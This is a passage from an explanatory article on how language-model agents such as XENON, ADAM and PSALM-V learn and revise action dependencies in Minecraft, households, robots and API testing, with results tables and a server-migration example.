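1. It chooses an item that it hasn't made yet, preferring items with few requirements.
2. For that item and everything it requires, XENON chooses an action: mine, craft or smelt. It reuses an action that has worked before. If there isn't one, the language model picks from the actions that XENON hasn't ruled out.
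3. A separate program, the controller, plays the game and reports success or failure.
4. The first time an attempt produces an item, XENON replaces the guessed requirements with what the agent used.
5. After a failure, XENON counts it against the action. It rules out an action for that item once failures outnumber successes by two.
6. When it has ruled out all three actions, XENON concludes that the requirements are wrong. It replaces them with the requirements of the three items it has made whose names are most similar. It also clears the item's record of failed actions.
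7. If the item still fails after several revisions, XENON suspects that it doesn't exist, and removes it from the requirements of everything that depends on it. In case the item is real but hard to make, XENON also tries again with eight of every resource it has learned to use.

A failed attempt can mean that the action was wrong or that something was missing. XENON first treats the failure as a wrong action. For an item it has never made, it changes the dependencies only after six failed attempts, two with each action. It then clears the record of those failures because the right action may have failed only for lack of materials.

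The iron nugget example shows why XENON borrows requirements from similar items. A nugget is made from an iron ingot, but the 7B model predicted that it required iron ore and a crafting table. The model gave the same wrong answer even after it was shown its failed attempt and the correct requirements for an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and an iron shovel.

Combining the requirements of those three items gives a furnace, iron ore, coal, sticks, iron ingots and a crafting table. Most of these are unnecessary, but the list includes the ingot, so crafting can now succeed. The change in the inventory then shows that only an ingot was used to make the nugget. XENON deliberately adds extra dependencies and removes them once an attempt succeeds.

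### Changing the game's requirements

Lee and colleagues then changed the game so that some of the model's knowledge about Minecraft was wrong. They used a text version in which the controller never fails, so a failed attempt could come only from a wrong action or a wrong dependency. For seven items, they replaced one requirement with another item chosen at random. In a separate test, they changed which action made those items.

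The table shows the share of the 67 goal items with correct dependencies after 3,000 steps. Each row after the first shows the result with only one part of XENON changed.

| Version | Ordinary game | Changed requirements | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The model corrects its own dependencies | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| No correction of dependencies after failures | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
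| The model corrects its own actions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| No correction of actions after failures | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The items, their names, the controller and the time limit were the same in both games, so this experiment separates prior knowledge from other causes of error. If the weaker versions had failed only because the model misread its prompts or lost track of long plans, they should have scored about the same in both games. Without correction, the score fell from 0.53 in the real game to 0.13 in the other, so most of the original score must have depended on guesses that happened to match the real game.

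The drop overstates how much false knowledge the model had. The researchers changed seven requirements, but a fall of 0.40 amounts to about 27 items. An agent that can't make a stone pickaxe can't get iron or make anything from it, so one wrong dependency can prevent it from learning many others.

The model's own corrections are harder to interpret. They raised the score by only 0.04 in the ordinary game, but by 0.17 in the changed one. The new requirements were also random, so even a model with no bias toward the old ones would have struggled to guess them. The repeated answer about the iron nugget is better evidence that the model kept a false belief.

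In another test, the researchers changed the requirements halfway through and told each agent which items had changed, but not how. The version that relied on the model's own corrections relearned 80% of the changed dependencies, and XENON relearned all of them. Part of the model's difficulty in the main experiment may therefore have been that it wasn't told which of its dependencies might be wrong.

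These tests used the same 7B model for all self-correction, so they don't show how well a much stronger model would correct itself. XENON's method depends less on the model, and its score stayed near perfect with a 4B planner.

The last two rows of the table show why XENON also has to track actions. If the agent keeps trying to craft an item it now has to smelt, it will fail even with the right list of requirements.

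### Success with more than the task needed

An inventory shows which ingredients an attempt used up, but many requirements, such as a pickaxe, are still there afterwards. When XENON mines a new item, it records the best pickaxe it is carrying as the requirement. Coal needs only a wooden pickaxe, but if the agent first mines coal while carrying an iron one, XENON records that coal needs an iron pickaxe. Later successes won't correct this, because XENON replaces an item's requirements only after the first success or after repeated failures. The error was probably rare in the text version, given the score of 0.97.

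The server move has the same problem. Restoring the data doesn't use up the software, so a successful restore on a fully prepared server gives no reason to remove the false dependency.

Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, solve this by taking things away. Their Minecraft agent works out the requirements of each action as follows:

1. It starts with every item it has seen so far, takes the action several times, and records what it gained and lost.
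2. A language model uses those records to propose which items the action needs.
3. The agent tries the action with only the proposed items. If this keeps failing, the model proposes a new set.
4. The agent removes one proposed item at a time and tries again. If the action ever works without an item, the agent drops that dependency.

For example, the model may propose that making planks requires logs and a crafting table. The agent can make planks without the table but not without the logs, so it keeps only logs as a requirement. The graph it learned differed from the correct one by about 2 edges on average, compared with 32 for a graph with no edges.

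The method still depended on the model's proposals. With GPT-4 Turbo, it found the right answer in all 35 cases, both in the ordinary game and in one with changed recipes. With Llama 2 70B, it found the right answer in 23 cases in the ordinary game and 16 in the changed one.

When a plan needs only one of two items, such as two copies of a backup, testing the removal of each separately makes both look unnecessary. As in the removal test for orderings, the tester should keep items from earlier tests out of the plan while testing the next one.

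### When the controller can't carry out the test

XENON learned less in versions of the game where the controller could fail. It got about 90% of the dependencies right with a capable controller, and about 60% with a weaker one that played from the screen image. Accuracy levelled off at around 40% both when the model corrected itself and when there was no correction.

The weaker controller prevented XENON from learning any of the six goals that involve redstone, a mineral used in mechanical devices. The model's first guesses about them were entirely wrong, and the controller couldn't gather eight of every resource for another try. But when the researchers supplied the correct graph, XENON succeeded in 75% of its attempts at redstone goals with the same controller, because carrying out a correct plan requires much less gathering than discovering one.

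Lee and colleagues adapted ADAM's approach for comparison. Their version required eight gold ingots, among other things, before it would try anything new. The weaker controller never collected more than seven units of gold in an episode, so this agent learned no new dependencies.

Weak control also makes it harder to tell whether an item exists, because an agent may repeatedly fail to obtain even a real item. XENON did poorly with items that depended on an invented one, though every other method scored 0. The paper gives XENON's result as 0.33 "out of 12", which could mean four items or a third of one item.

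### Households, robots and web services

*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to simulated households and a real robot arm. Its system has a language model guess each action's preconditions and effects, plans with those rules, and revises them when an attempt fails. Before revising a rule, it checks whether the failure came from a wrong description of the scene, such as one that omits an object, to avoid changing a rule that was correct.

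PSALM-V also keeps a belief score for each guessed condition, starting at 1. If the model doesn't repeat the guess in the next round, the score falls to 0.8, and after a second round without it, to 0.64. If the model proposes the opposite condition, the score falls from 1 to 0.66 in one round. The system uses these scores as probabilities when it chooses rules for its next plan, so a false precondition that the model proposed only once gradually drops out.

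On the household tasks, PSALM-V completed 74%, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 planning directly. Some of that difference may come from PSALM-V's chance to reset and try again. On three tasks with real blocks, it recovered all the action rules after an average of 9.3 steps, even though the robot arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct action. It met only two-thirds of the goal conditions there, so learning the rules didn't guarantee that the robot could follow them.

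Software testing also suits this approach, because a failed request to a test server usually does little harm. *A Multi-Agent Approach for REST API Testing with Semantic Graphs* (2024) describes AutoRestTest, a tool for testing web services. It predicts that one operation depends on another when the first needs an input whose name resembles that of a value the second returns. For example, an operation that returns a customer number probably has to come before one that needs it as input.

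The tool then raises or lowers its confidence in each dependency as it sends requests. It checks the guesses by reusing values from successful requests, according to a tool paper, *AutoRestTest* (2025). If no name is similar enough, it starts with the three closest matches, which will often include false dependencies. The version in *AutoRestTest at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (2026) also adds dependencies that it discovers during testing.

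### When failure is expensive

XENON's six failures per item are harmless in a game, but the number grows with the number of available actions, because XENON has to rule out every action before it treats a dependency as possibly false. With 45 actions instead of 3, the same rule requires 90 failures, and the time XENON needed to learn the graph rose from about 1,400 steps to 10,000. A company restoring its only copy of customer data can't risk that many failures.

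A planner can instead learn only from plans that worked. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) shows how to build cautious rules from such records, so that any plan made with them is guaranteed to work. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends this to rules that apply to any object of the right kind. The learner starts by assuming that an action needs every possible condition, and drops a condition only when the action has succeeded without it.

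The cautious rules avoid missing preconditions but include extra ones. If the company has always installed the software before restoring data, the rules will keep requiring that order indefinitely. The guarantee also covers only conditions that the records include. If nobody recorded whether the server had enough disk space, the learner can't make that a precondition.

Records that include failures can reveal more without any new risk. Bui and colleagues derived preconditions from logs that recorded each household action, the situation and whether the action worked. They recovered 14 of 16 rules in their original simulator and 13 of 16 in houses new to the system. Someone still had to collect the failures, but doing so in a simulator caused no physical damage.

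For the server move, the company could try restoring a copy of the data to a spare machine before installing the software. If the restore works and the spare machine matches the real one, the company can drop the dependency. If it fails, the company should check the restore command and the copied data before concluding that the restore needs the software.
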